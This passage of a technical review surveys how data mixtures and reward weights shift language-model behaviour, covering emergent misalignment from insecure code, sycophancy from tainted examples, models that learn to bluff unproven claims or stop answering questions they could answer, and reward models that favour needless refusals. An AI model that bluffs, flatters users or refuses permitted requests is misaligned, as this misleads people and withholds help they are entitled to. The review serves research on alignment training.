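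One way to raise accuracy is to discard some of the facts so that the rest repeat more often. At r = 0.2, training on all 1.28 million biographies gave an accuracy of 0.42%. Keeping a random 25%, 50% or 56.25% of them raised it to 23.5%, 37.5% and 39.8% respectively, but keeping 62.5% gave only 1.2%.

That last step is the clearest flip in the paper. The scores seem to include the discarded biographies. If so, the model had learned about 71% of the biographies it trained on when there were 720,000 of them, but about 2% when there were 800,000, even though each biography appeared only 10% less often. Under the threshold rule, that drop in frequency is equivalent to lowering the ratio for the full set from about 0.31 to 0.29 (calculated for this report). This fits the earlier sweep, where accuracy was near zero at 0.3 and high at 0.4.

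The other remedy is to restate facts in fewer words. Gu and colleagues added short entries with only a name, birth date and occupation to real biographies from Wikipedia, while keeping the ratio at 0.1. When the added entries equaled 10% of the original dataset's tokens, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, it learned 20 times as many.

### Harmful and incorrect data in fine-tuning

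A common concern in fine-tuning is how much bad data a model can be trained on before its behavior changes. Much of the evidence is about emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with different shares of incorrect ones. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice but not until 75% for code. The model may well have been changing gradually before it reached these apparent thresholds. An internal feature that they link to toxic characters was already more active at 5% incorrect data, when the misalignment score was still zero. The score could have missed earlier changes because the grader applied a strict cut-off to each response.

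*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) also used GPT-4o, with five data mixtures containing 10% to 90% correct data. In finance, health and law, performance rose sharply between 10% and 25% correct data and then leveled off. Answers to moral questions became noticeably worse only when more than 75% of the data was incorrect, and incorrect code had no effect on those answers. The paper calls 50% correct data a clear threshold, but the curves it describes fit early saturation better. It also contradicts itself, reporting in the abstract that 10–25% incorrect data dramatically harms performance but calling the effect insignificant in the results section.

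The result also depends on the other data in the mixture and on the test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, misaligned answers to standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. Models trained only on insecure code do give misaligned answers to such questions, so a developer who relied on this test would see the change only between 90% and 100% insecure code.

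But the models had already changed at much lower shares of insecure code. When Dubiński and colleagues told them to format their answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure training examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when insecure code made up 20% of the training data and 25.0% when it made up 90%. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 31.2% and 43.3%. The average rose with the share throughout, and most of the rise for GPT-4o had occurred by 20%.

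Results on individual questions were less orderly. On some, misalignment appeared abruptly beyond a certain share, and on others it peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. To check that the peaks weren't noise, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and trough didn't overlap. These results are the best evidence from fine-tuning that a smooth average can hide abrupt changes.

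Other experiments mostly found gradual change on average:

- *Layer of Truth*, from 2025, continued the pretraining of several models on text containing false facts. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that models preferred the false version 5–9% of the time when its share was 10%, 27–33% at a share of 50%, and over 55% at 90% and above. During training, though, models often held to the true answer for a long time and then switched quickly.
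- *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) added unrelated conversations to harmful financial, medical and sports advice. This reduced misalignment slightly in some cases but never removed it.
- *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) is an exception. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, jumped at about 250 tainted examples and then stayed roughly level. The experiment varied the number of tainted examples, so it doesn't translate directly into a threshold for their share.

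A small share of the training data can also have a large effect without any sign of a threshold. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, as about 1% of the pretraining text, reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 9% on one set of questions. With only two points, we can't tell whether the change between them was gradual or abrupt.

### Safety data

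Varying the share of safety examples is the closest match to varying the weight on safety in the running example. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) did this with 7-billion-parameter Mistral and Qwen models. As the share rose, safety improved and general usefulness gradually declined. At very high shares, safety stopped improving but usefulness kept falling. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found a similar trade-off when it combined 4,000 safety examples with between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones.

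Sometimes a small amount of data causes nearly all the change. In *SAFEPATH* (2025), training a reasoning model on 10% of the safety set, only eight examples, greatly reduced its harmful responses, and going from 10% to 100% changed little. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a bend in the curve for a small Brazilian Portuguese model. An early version, whose fine-tuning data was only 10.6% general examples, refused half of the harmless test requests. Raising that share to about 48.5% fixed most of the problem. The early tests had at most 34 questions, and the developers changed other parts of the mixture between versions. But a later sweep that changed only the general share, from 10% to 60%, showed the same bend.

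More safety data doesn't always make a model safer. *GR-SAP* (2026) mixed safety examples into fine-tuning on mathematics. For OLMo 2, a 10% share of safety examples cut the rate of harmful responses on a test of adversarial prompts from 2.94% to 1.67%. But when the share approached 30%, the rate often rose again, and for Llama 3 it went from 0.86% to 8.07%. *DataRx* (2026) found that the effect depended on the dataset. A few examples from one safety dataset helped considerably, while adding more from another made models less safe. When safety improved, models usually also refused more harmless requests.

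Harmful data can produce reversals too. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that adding toxic text to pretraining made the base model steadily more toxic. Up to a point, though, models pretrained on more toxic text were less toxic after developers steered them away from toxicity. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026) found that some hidden behaviors were strongest at intermediate shares of tainted data and nearly absent at both ends of the range.

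A weighted sum can't by itself make a model less safe when the weight on safety rises. If the higher weight selected a less safe outcome, that outcome would have to be better on the other objective, and the lower weight would already have favored it. So when more safety data makes a model less safe, either the test measures something different from the training loss, or training isn't finding the best model for the mixture. Changing the ratio more slowly wouldn't fix either problem.

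## Do language models flip between helpfulness and safety?

No published sweep of helpfulness and safety weights clearly shows a language model flipping between the two. Average scores mostly change gradually, but they could do so even if the response to each request flipped abruptly at a different weight. Most sweeps also test only a few weights. The clearest abrupt changes appear in a related choice, whether a model answers a question or says it doesn't know. Small models have switched almost completely from one behavior to the other between different reward settings, some of which were close together.

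### How a trade-off curve is made

To plot a safety-helpfulness curve, a developer uses two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The developer picks a grid of weights for the two rewards and trains a separate copy of the language model at each one. Every copy answers the same test prompts, and its average helpfulness and harmlessness scores give one point on the graph.

*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed this procedure with Llama-3.1-8B. It gave one objective a weight of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.9 and the other the rest, so each curve has six points.

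The finished graph usually leaves out the weights, so a line between two distant points can hide a flip, as it can in a plot of reward against KL divergence. Summary measures may not reveal the flip either. Tan and colleagues use one called preference compliance, which compares the direction of the weights with the direction of the two average rewards and gives a perfect match a score of 1. For their six weights, calculations for this reference give a score of 0.90 to a model that earns equal rewards on both objectives whatever the weights, and 0.89 to a model that jumps from rewards of (0, 1) to (1, 0) just above the middle. Tan and colleagues report compliance above 0.9 on one dataset, which a model could almost reach without responding to the weights.

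They also measure the distance from a reference front to the nearest solution each method found. But they built the reference front from the tested methods' best solutions, so this measure can't detect a compromise that none of the methods found.

### The early sweeps

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate data for the two goals, with a core set of 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They varied the mixture used to train the reward model in steps of 10%, and found that a reward model trained on only one kind of data did worse than chance on the other. Because the experiment varied only the reward model's training data, it shows how strongly the two goals conflict but not how a trained assistant moves between them.

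How Bai and colleagues collected their data may have made compromises harder to learn. In the helpfulness conversations, crowdworkers picked the better of two responses, and the conversation continued from that one. In the harmlessness conversations, they picked the more harmful response so that they could fully trick the model. Bai and colleagues believe this difference made it hard to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend having people choose the better response in both. In the running example, the reward model's training data probably contained many harmful full answers and few good partial ones.

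*Safe RLHF* (2023) includes a sweep of fixed weights as a baseline for a method that adjusts the weight during training. The reward was helpfulness minus ν times a harm score, with ν at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the scale used here, these values run from w = 0.99 down to w = 0.01. At ν = 0.5 and below, training pushed helpfulness too far at the expense of harmlessness, and at ν = 5 and above it did the reverse. At ν = 1 and 2, both objectives improved, but less than they did with the adaptive method.

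Those two settings are w = 0.5 and w = 0.33, and their neighbors are w = 0.67 and w = 0.17. The averages therefore passed through a middle region at least 0.17 wide, which a sharp flip at a single weight would not produce. The averages don't show whether individual prompts also had a middle region.

### Sweeps from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers tend to sweep the weights in their own steerable methods, so plain weighted sums get little attention relative to how widely they are used. Even a sweep that appears to use an ordinary weighted sum can differ from the plain case in important ways.

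*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on w₁ times a helpfulness objective plus 1 − w₁ times a harmlessness objective. Each objective was the reward of the best of four sampled responses, because a developer would later choose among the model's samples. In the running example, a model that gives full answers with probability p has a best-of-four helpfulness of 1 − (1 − p)⁴ and a best-of-four safety of 1 − p⁴. Because these scores are curved, the best p rises gradually, from 32% at w₁ = 0.1 to 50% at w₁ = 0.5 and 68% at w₁ = 0.9. Under an ordinary weighted sum, a mixture could at best tie with the better of always or never giving full answers.

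The same experiment held the KL divergence at a target of 0.1 for every weight instead of fixing β. A fixed β makes the change gradual. With ordinary rewards, fixing the divergence would have brought back an abrupt but smaller flip. Suppose the reference policy gives the full answer and the refusal equally often, and the trained policy may diverge from it by up to 0.1 on that prompt. The best policy then gives full answers 72% of the time at every weight above 0.5 and 28% at every weight below it.

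Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give useful endpoints for fixed mixtures of training data in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*. They trained a Llama 3 model on pairs of better and worse responses using direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. The helpfulness column below shows how often a judge preferred the model's responses to a baseline's.

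| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Both at once | 99.5% | 54.4% |

The mixed model reached 99.5% harmless at a win rate of 54.4%, where the straight line between the two single-objective models is at about 56% harmless. It is far on the better side of the line, like the stronger partial answer in the running example, so ordinary mixed training found a good compromise between these endpoints. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the mixed run built its pairs from 16 sampled responses per prompt. It also covers only one mixture, so it can't show how abruptly behavior changes on either side of that mixture.

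### Methods built to be steerable

Unlike a plain weighted sum, Tan and colleagues' method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, temporarily reduces an objective's penalty when a response is bad for that objective but good for the others. This lets training pass through a worse region on its way to a better compromise. As the weights went from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1), the distribution of each reward moved steadily toward higher values as its weight rose. They published histograms, which are more informative than averages because they might have shown two humps, instead of one that moves, if half the prompts had flipped together.

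Tan and colleagues also tested one prompt at all six weights. It asked whether flight attendants need special training. The model gave informative answers at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, with the most detail at 0.6 and 0.7, but at 0.9 it replied that it didn't understand the question. The paper calls this the helpfulness weight and says the answers become more informative as it rises, which the reply at 0.9 contradicts. The weight was probably for harmlessness, since the model trained only on harmlessness gives similar empty replies elsewhere in the paper, and the histograms list harmlessness first.

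This is the closest published result to a flip on a single prompt, but it is weak evidence. It includes only one response per weight, sampled with enough randomness that another attempt could have gone differently, and it includes no weight between 0.7 and 0.9. The question is also harmless, so the final reply lost helpfulness without any obvious gain in safety.

*FIRM*, by Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues (2026), also reports smooth movement. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct across several simulated clients, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. At each step, the method computes a separate gradient for each objective, then chooses weights for combining them based on both the gradients and a developer's preference between the objectives. Models trained with different preferences ended up at different points along the trade-off, and a higher preference for an objective led to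 a higher reward on it. Because the method keeps readjusting its weights, these results don't show that fixed weights would have moved the model as smoothly.

### Why a smooth average can hide flips

In the earlier example, the average rose in steps because the three requests had different thresholds. With many prompts, the average follows the distribution of their thresholds as w rises, and its slope at any weight depends on how many prompts switch there.

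The table compares three invented models. In the first, every prompt flips completely, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the second, no prompt flips, and the model gives each one a full answer with probability w. In the third, every prompt flips, with thresholds spread evenly between 0.48 and 0.52. The last column gives the chance that two samples from the second model for the same prompt are of the same kind.

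| w | Full answers, spread thresholds | Full answers, every prompt mixed | Full answers, bunched thresholds | Two samples agree, every prompt mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 82% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 58% |
| 0.49 | 49% | 49% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 51% | 51% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 70% | 100% | 58% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 82% |

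The first model flips on every prompt and the second on none, yet their averages are identical at every weight. Sampling each prompt repeatedly distinguishes them, because the first model's samples for the same prompt always agree.

Bunched thresholds show up in the average only if the grid of weights is fine enough. At a weight of 0.5, half the prompts get full answers and half get refusals, and a change of 0.02 in either direction makes the behavior uniform. A developer who tried only 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 would see averages of 0, 50% and 100%, and might mistake the middle point for a compromise that a small error in the weight wouldn't disturb.

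A group of prompts can also switch together even when thresholds are widely spread overall. If 3% of the test prompts are about chemistry and all of them switch at w = 0.4, while the rest have evenly spread thresholds, the overall average rises by 3 percentage points at w = 0.4. That rise is easy to mistake for noise, but people asking about chemistry see a complete reversal.

A KL penalty makes the switch on each prompt less abrupt. In the running example with β = 0.05, most of the switch happens over a range of weights about 0.11 wide. When thresholds vary widely across prompts, the average behavior therefore still changes far more gradually than the behavior on any single prompt.

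### Answering or admitting ignorance

When a model is trained to say "I don't know", researchers can calculate the threshold above which answering earns more reward than abstaining. A common reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model would be right with probability q, answering earns q − λ(1 − q) on average, which is above 0 when q is above λ/(1 + λ). *TIAR* (2026) points out that the usual setting, λ = 1, puts this threshold at 0.5 for every question, however hard.

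Each question has its own switching penalty, λ = q/(1 − q), where q is the model's chance of answering correctly. The model switches from answering to abstaining at λ = 1 on a question it gets right half the time, at λ = 4 on one it gets right 80% of the time, and at λ = 19 on one it gets right 95% of the time. As λ rises, the model should therefore stop answering the hardest questions first and the easiest last, so the overall answer rate should fall gradually.

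Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a much more abrupt change in *Abstention as an Action*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia, mixing questions it usually got right with enough hard ones that answering everything would lose points. For 500 of the easier questions, they tracked the exact probability that the model would answer, read from its first token. The median fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. The model still got 94–97% of these questions right when forced to answer, so it was declining questions it could answer correctly. When they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

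The hard questions had led the model to abstain on the easy ones too. In theory, each question has its own threshold, but one network decides about all of them, so a change that favors abstaining on hard questions can spread to the rest. Che and colleagues prove that a policy with a separate setting for each question wouldn't collapse this way. In their simulation, the model got each question right either 90% or 20% of the time, so ideally it would stop answering the easy questions when the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, exceeds 9, and the hard ones when it exceeds 0.25. But collapse becomes possible once answering everything loses points on average, which happens at a λ of about 1.2 given the simulation's mean accuracy of 55%. At λ = 1 nothing collapsed, and at λ = 4.5 the trained policy answered nothing, even when the best policy would have answered 47% of the questions.

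The live experiment shows a sudden collapse during training, but it didn't sweep λ, so it doesn't show a flip between neighboring penalties. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

*Honesty Is a Race*, by Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), compared reward settings. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics with the same kind of reward. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, which puts the predicted threshold at λ = 2.3. In both runs at a penalty of about 9, the model ended up answering at most 3% of problems, while in the one run at about 3 it kept answering. The outcomes are nearly opposite, but one penalty is three times the other, so the change between them could be fairly gradual.

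Their logic task tested weights that were closer together. A 3-billion-parameter model had to decide whether a statement followed from given rules. It received a reward of b for claiming that the statement followed, and the claim wasn't checked if the model gave no valid proof. It received r for showing that the statement didn't follow, if a checker accepted the demonstration. For statements that don't follow, b acts as the weight on bluffing and r as the weight on honest work. When b made up 49% of b + r, both runs collapsed into bluffing, with at most 3% honest verdicts. At 45%, all four runs recovered and ended 68–85% honest, though they trained for 160 steps instead of 100. At about 45.3%, one of two runs collapsed.

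A shift of about four percentage points in the reward's balance therefore separated consistent bluffing from mostly honest answers. This fits the definition of a flip. Bottman and Oblomkov could roughly predict where it would happen from the model's success rate before reinforcement learning. But on a harder version of the task, three runs just below the threshold ended 20–47% honest, so intermediate behavior is possible.

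Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily also caused problems. In a similar task, two models had to say whether programs were correct or buggy, and only a claim of a bug needed evidence. When the expected reward for trying to prove a bug was 0.95 times the reward for calling the program correct, both models collapsed into calling buggy programs correct. At 2 times, they recognized 79% and 78% of the correct programs, about as many as before training. At 3 times, they recognized only 45% and 52%. This resembles a safety reward that is too weak at one setting and causes needless refusals at another, with the usable range in between.

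These experiments concern honesty and ignorance, but the choice between answering and refusing is similar. In both cases, a model can give either a substantive response or a safe default that is available for any prompt, and a habit learned on some prompts can spread to others.

### Length penalties

Length penalties are a useful comparison because a very short answer is also an easy default. *ExpThink* (2026) reduced the reward for correct but wordy answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When that reward was 0, the same as for a wrong answer, the model learned to write very short answers that were mostly wrong. A reward of 0.3 restored some of the accuracy but was still too harsh. At 0.7, accuracy rose by 2–7 points on most tests, but responses became over 50% longer. The usable range was narrow, but the model's behavior changed only partially at its edges.

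Behavior might change in stages because the point at which short answers become better rewarded depends on a problem's difficulty. If a long answer is right with probability L and a short one with probability S, the short one earns more reward on average when the reward for a correct long answer is below S/L. On an easy problem where S is 0.9 and L is 0.95, that threshold is 0.95. On a hard problem where S is 0.1 and L is 0.6, it is 0.17. As the reward for long answers fell, the model would switch to short answers on most problems before the hardest ones, and at a reward of 0 it would switch on all of them.

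Accuracy can drop abruptly even when answer length doesn't. According to *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), an excessive length penalty can make answers shorter than the model needs to solve the problem, and accuracy then collapses.

Other experiments found no collapse, or found that the form of the penalty mattered more than its size. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), penalizing every reasoning step by the same amount badly hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model on difficult competition problems. Spreading a fixed total penalty evenly over the steps avoided this harm, and average accuracy matched the paper's own method at 53.4%. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, described earlier, found that length changed smoothly.

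*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) varied the weights on accuracy and length and found that outputs grew longer whichever weight was larger. The paper attributes this to a mismatch in scale between the two rewards, which let accuracy dominate even when its weight was smaller. If so, the larger length weight was on the same side of the threshold as the smaller one, and the sweep couldn't have revealed a flip.

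### Conflict inside reward models

The trade-off between helpfulness and safety can cause problems in the reward model before any policy is trained. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. The harmlessness-only models scored the right response higher on just 18% of easy general-instruction comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. They also favored refusals almost everywhere, and were correct on only 6% of comparisons where the right response was to answer a harmless request that sounded dangerous. Bai and colleagues had found the same below-chance pattern four years earlier.

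Models trained on both kinds of data kept only part of what the specialists could do. The mixed models got 57% of the helpfulness comparisons and 62% of the harmlessness comparisons right, counting only those that at least one specialist got right. They retained simple refusals and ordinary helpfulness much better than subtler judgments.

Tanwar and Atanasova traced some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness to individual neurons. Nearly half of the neurons they linked to one goal were also linked to the other. These shared neurons made up under 5% of the total, but copying their activity into a mixed model shifted its judgments in opposite directions, depending on whether the activity came from a helpfulness model or a harmlessness model.

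Even when a mixed model ranked two responses correctly, its scores were closer to zero than a specialist's. A smaller difference in reward makes the change on each prompt more gradual at a given β. But if the full answer and the refusal earn almost the same reward on many prompts, many of those prompts are close to their thresholds, and a small change in the balance could switch them together. Tanwar and Atanasova didn't train policies with these reward models, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

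### Making better compromises available

Changing a reward weight can only change which of its available answers a model prefers. In the running example, raising the partial answer's scores from 0.4 to 0.6 removed the direct jump, and training on better compromises is meant to do the same for real prompts. OpenAI's safe-completion training has a similar aim.

Huang and colleagues argue that many training prompts leave little room for compromise. They sampled 16, 32 and 64 responses to prompts that tested only safety. The model usually stayed safe, but over 30% of its responses got the lowest of five helpfulness scores, and sampling more didn't help. They conclude that the prompt limits the rewards a response can earn. That conclusion may be too strong, because they sampled only one model and a better one might write responses that earn more.

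Their remedy, MORA, finds prompts on which the model does badly on one goal and has a language model combine each with a request that involves the other. It keeps versions that draw both acceptable and unacceptable responses, then trains on the pair of responses with the largest difference in reward. Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.6% when training on both goals at once. They didn't test whether behavior also became less sensitive to the weights, though better partial answers should have that effect.

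### The missing per-prompt data

To find flips between helpfulness and safety, a researcher would have to test the same borderline prompts at closely spaced reward weights. They would need to do several training runs at each weight, sample many responses to each prompt, and label each response as a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal. Steps of 0.02 between 0.3 and 0.7, with three runs at each weight, would require training 63 models. This is feasible for a model with a billion parameters, and a coarse first sweep could show where the fine steps are needed.

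If the responses to each prompt switch between full answers and refusals within one or two weight steps, and samples for the same prompt agree before and after the switch, the model flips, even if the average across prompts changes smoothly. If samples for the same prompt disagree over a wide range of weights, the model is mixing full answers with refusals. If partial answers are the most common response over several steps, training has produced a compromise between helpfulness and safety.

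No one appears to have published data on how response probabilities change with the reward weights for helpfulness and safety. Che and colleagues measured the probability of answering each question, but tracked it over training steps at a fixed penalty. Tan and colleagues varied the weights but showed only one response to one prompt at each setting. The direct evidence for flips is therefore weak, as is the evidence against them. The abstention and bluffing experiments make flips plausible, especially in small models with an easy default response, while weight sweeps since 2023 suggest that average behavior often includes usable compromises between the two goals.

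## When does an abrupt change come from the training process?

An abrupt change in a sweep doesn't prove that the best policy changed abruptly, because training may not find the best policy for its weights, and the effective weights may differ from the ones a developer sets. Either effect can produce a jump where the theory predicts none, or move a jump to a different weight.

### Two corners and a saddle point

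In *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, Degrave and Korshunova (2021) used a toy problem to show how much the starting point can matter. They trained two models with the same losses and optimizer, minimizing one loss plus α times another by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that lowers the total fastest. One model had a convex front, and changing α moved the solution along it. The other had a concave front, and every run ended at one of two corners, where the model ignored one of the losses.

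By the tangent-line argument, no value of α makes a compromise on such a front the best outcome. Gradient descent doesn't settle on a compromise either, because any compromise where the gradient of the total loss is zero is a saddle point. The loss rises if you move off the front from there, but falls if you move along it in either direction.

At most weights only one corner is best, yet gradient descent can end at either. Degrave and Korshunova point out that α mainly changes how many starting points lead to each corner. A version of the running example shows the same thing. Suppose a system has a level of detail d, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full answer, and its scores are

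helpfulness = d − 0.4d(1 − d)

safety = 1 − d − 0.4d(1 − d)

The weaker partial answer is at d = 0.5, where both scores are 0.4. Training changes d in small steps to raise the weighted sum. For weights w between 0.3 and 0.7, the tipping point is d = 1.75 − 2.5w. A system that starts above it moves to the full answer, and one that starts below it moves to the refusal. The table and the later figures for the running example are calculated from these invented scores.

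| w | Tipping point | Share of starting points that lead to the full answer | Result from d = 0.2 | Result from d = 0.8 | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | 0 | refusal | refusal | refusal |
| 0.35 | 0.875 | 12.5% | refusal | refusal | refusal |
| 0.45 | 0.625 | 37.5% | refusal | full | refusal |
| 0.55 | 0.375 | 62.5% | refusal | full | full |
| 0.65 | 0.125 | 87.5% | full | full | full |
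| 0.75 | none | 100% | full | full | full |

The best policy flips at w = 0.5. A system that starts at 0.2 flips at w = 0.62, and one that starts at 0.8 flips at w = 0.38. Averaged over evenly spread starting points, helpfulness rises steadily from 0 to 1 as w goes from 0.3 to 0.7, even though every run ends at a corner. Averaging over runs can therefore hide flips, as averaging over prompts can.

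Degrave and Korshunova add that most real fronts probably mix convex and non-convex stretches. Each non-convex stretch divides the starting points, so a slight change in α can send the same starting model to a distant part of the front. Their evidence is a set of pictures of a toy problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens in large networks. In at least one language model, the small one described earlier that answered ten-option questions, the starting point determined where the model ended up.

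### Which objectives improve at each step

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derived a rule for what a single training step does to each objective. They consider a step that raises the average score while charging for KL divergence from the current policy. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, such a step multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(ηs), where s is the response's combined score and η is the step size. For small η, objective m changes by about

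η × Cov(rₘ, s)

where rₘ is the response's reward on that objective. The covariance is over the current policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. It is positive if responses with high combined scores also tend to do well on objective m, and in that case the objective improves. If it is negative, the objective gets worse even though the combined score rises.

When s is a weighted sum of rewards, Cov(rₘ, s) is the sum of each reward's weight times its covariance with rₘ. An objective can therefore decline despite a sizable weight if the current responses barely differ on it and those that do well on the other rewards tend to do badly on it. The covariance also changes as the policy changes, so an objective may improve early in training and decline later.

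Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a policy that chooses between two responses. Each step adds η times the difference in combined score to the log-odds, so the probability of the higher-scoring response rises steadily toward 1. The expected score on any objective that favors the other response falls at every step.

In the running example at w = 0.55, the full answer scores 0.1 more than the refusal. With η = 1, the log-odds of a full answer rise by 0.1 per step. A model that starts with 1% full answers needs about 46 steps to reach an even split, and at w = 0.51 it needs about 230. If every run stopped after 10 steps, the even split would be at w = 0.73. It would be at 0.52 after 100 steps and at 0.502 after 1,000. The model isn't stuck, so the jump is in the wrong place only because training hasn't finished.

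Stopping this idealized process after n steps gives the same policy as a KL penalty with β = 1/(ηn). Longer training therefore makes the change steeper and moves it toward 0.5.

### Nine methods on two families of models

Lu and Jiang then compared nine ways of combining objectives. Five work with rewards: an equally weighted sum, a scheme that changes the weights during training, a constrained method, smooth Chebyshev scalarization and PAMA. The other four, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, use each objective's gradient or loss. They also tested their own method, COVER, which raises an objective's weight when its covariance with the training signal falls below a target.

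In their main experiment, Lu and Jiang trained models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. They counted interference with an objective when it fell from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range while another objective improved.

On the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, every rival method except PAMA lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy from its peak, while clarity and conciseness improved. MGDA lost 42 points, and PAMA never learned the task. On Qwen3-1.7B, with the same training procedure, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives. PAMA again failed to learn, and only the plain weighted sum lost accuracy, falling 20 points as its responses shrank to about 210 tokens.

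That contrast probably makes the weighted sum look worse than it is. The curves come from single runs, and when Lu and Jiang repeated the experiment with GRPO, the weighted sum no longer interfered on Qwen3-1.7B. The difference between the two model families did persist under GRPO. It also appeared in larger models, where Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 67% to 51% in one run while Qwen3-8B's rose from 31% to 80%.

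In a control trained on accuracy alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B finished at 53.5% accuracy over three seeds, compared with 35.9% when all three rewards counted equally, so the extra rewards caused most of the drop in accuracy. The conciseness reward may have caused much of that drop. It gave a score of 1 to any response shorter than the average length of all training responses so far, so the standard tightened as responses shrank. A model trained on that reward alone ended up producing two-token responses.

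The covariance law explained some of these declines. On an instruction-following task, helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and ended slightly below where it started. But accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from its peak even though it had a negative covariance on almost no prompts. The law describes only the next step, so it doesn't predict where training will end.

To explain why models differ, Lu and Jiang analyzed when training makes steady progress toward the best combined score. Progress is faster when the model already gives the best response a fair probability. When it doesn't, training can stall near responses that satisfy only the easy objectives. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly because it relies on quantities that would take too much computation to calculate for modern language models.

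COVER's own results are mixed. At its strongest setting, it raised final accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B from 35.8% to 43.5%, mostly by raising the accuracy weight from a third of the total to 74%. At low settings, it did no better than equal weights. It also did not help a summarization model whose summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. COVER raised the weight on covering the source's main points to 68%, but coverage ended as low as it did with equal weights. Training of this kind can only change the probabilities of responses the model still gives, so a weight that would have worked at the start may do nothing after a collapse.

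The rival methods ended up with very different results on the instruction-following task, where helpfulness was just a word count, capped at 150 words. Chebyshev scalarization collapsed to one-token responses and PAMA to responses of the maximum length. MGDA and FAMO earned nearly full marks for helpfulness but followed fewer instructions. Only equal weights, the scheme that changes weights during training, and COVER kept all three scores above 0.69.

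Lu and Jiang also tried four sets of fixed weights on this task:

| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on following instructions | Weight on conciseness | Helpfulness | Following instructions | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.96 |

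Most of the change in helpfulness falls between weights of 0.34 and 0.45, a gap too wide to show whether the change was abrupt. The second row uses COVER's average weights over training. The score for following instructions was 0.68 with the weights fixed at those averages and 0.71 when they varied around them. The difference is small relative to the variation between seeds, but it suggests that the order in which different weights are applied during training can matter.

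### When the stated weights are not the effective ones

GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, usually adds up the weighted rewards and then divides by the spread of the totals within each group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no rewards and groups of two responses. If one response earns nothing, the normalized values are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other earns one reward or both, so succeeding at both goals counts no more than succeeding at one.

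Normalization can also cancel the weights, as in the earlier case where the answers differed only in length. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses per group, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference in score. A group with one full answer and one refusal therefore gives the same training signal at w = 0.51 as at w = 0.99.

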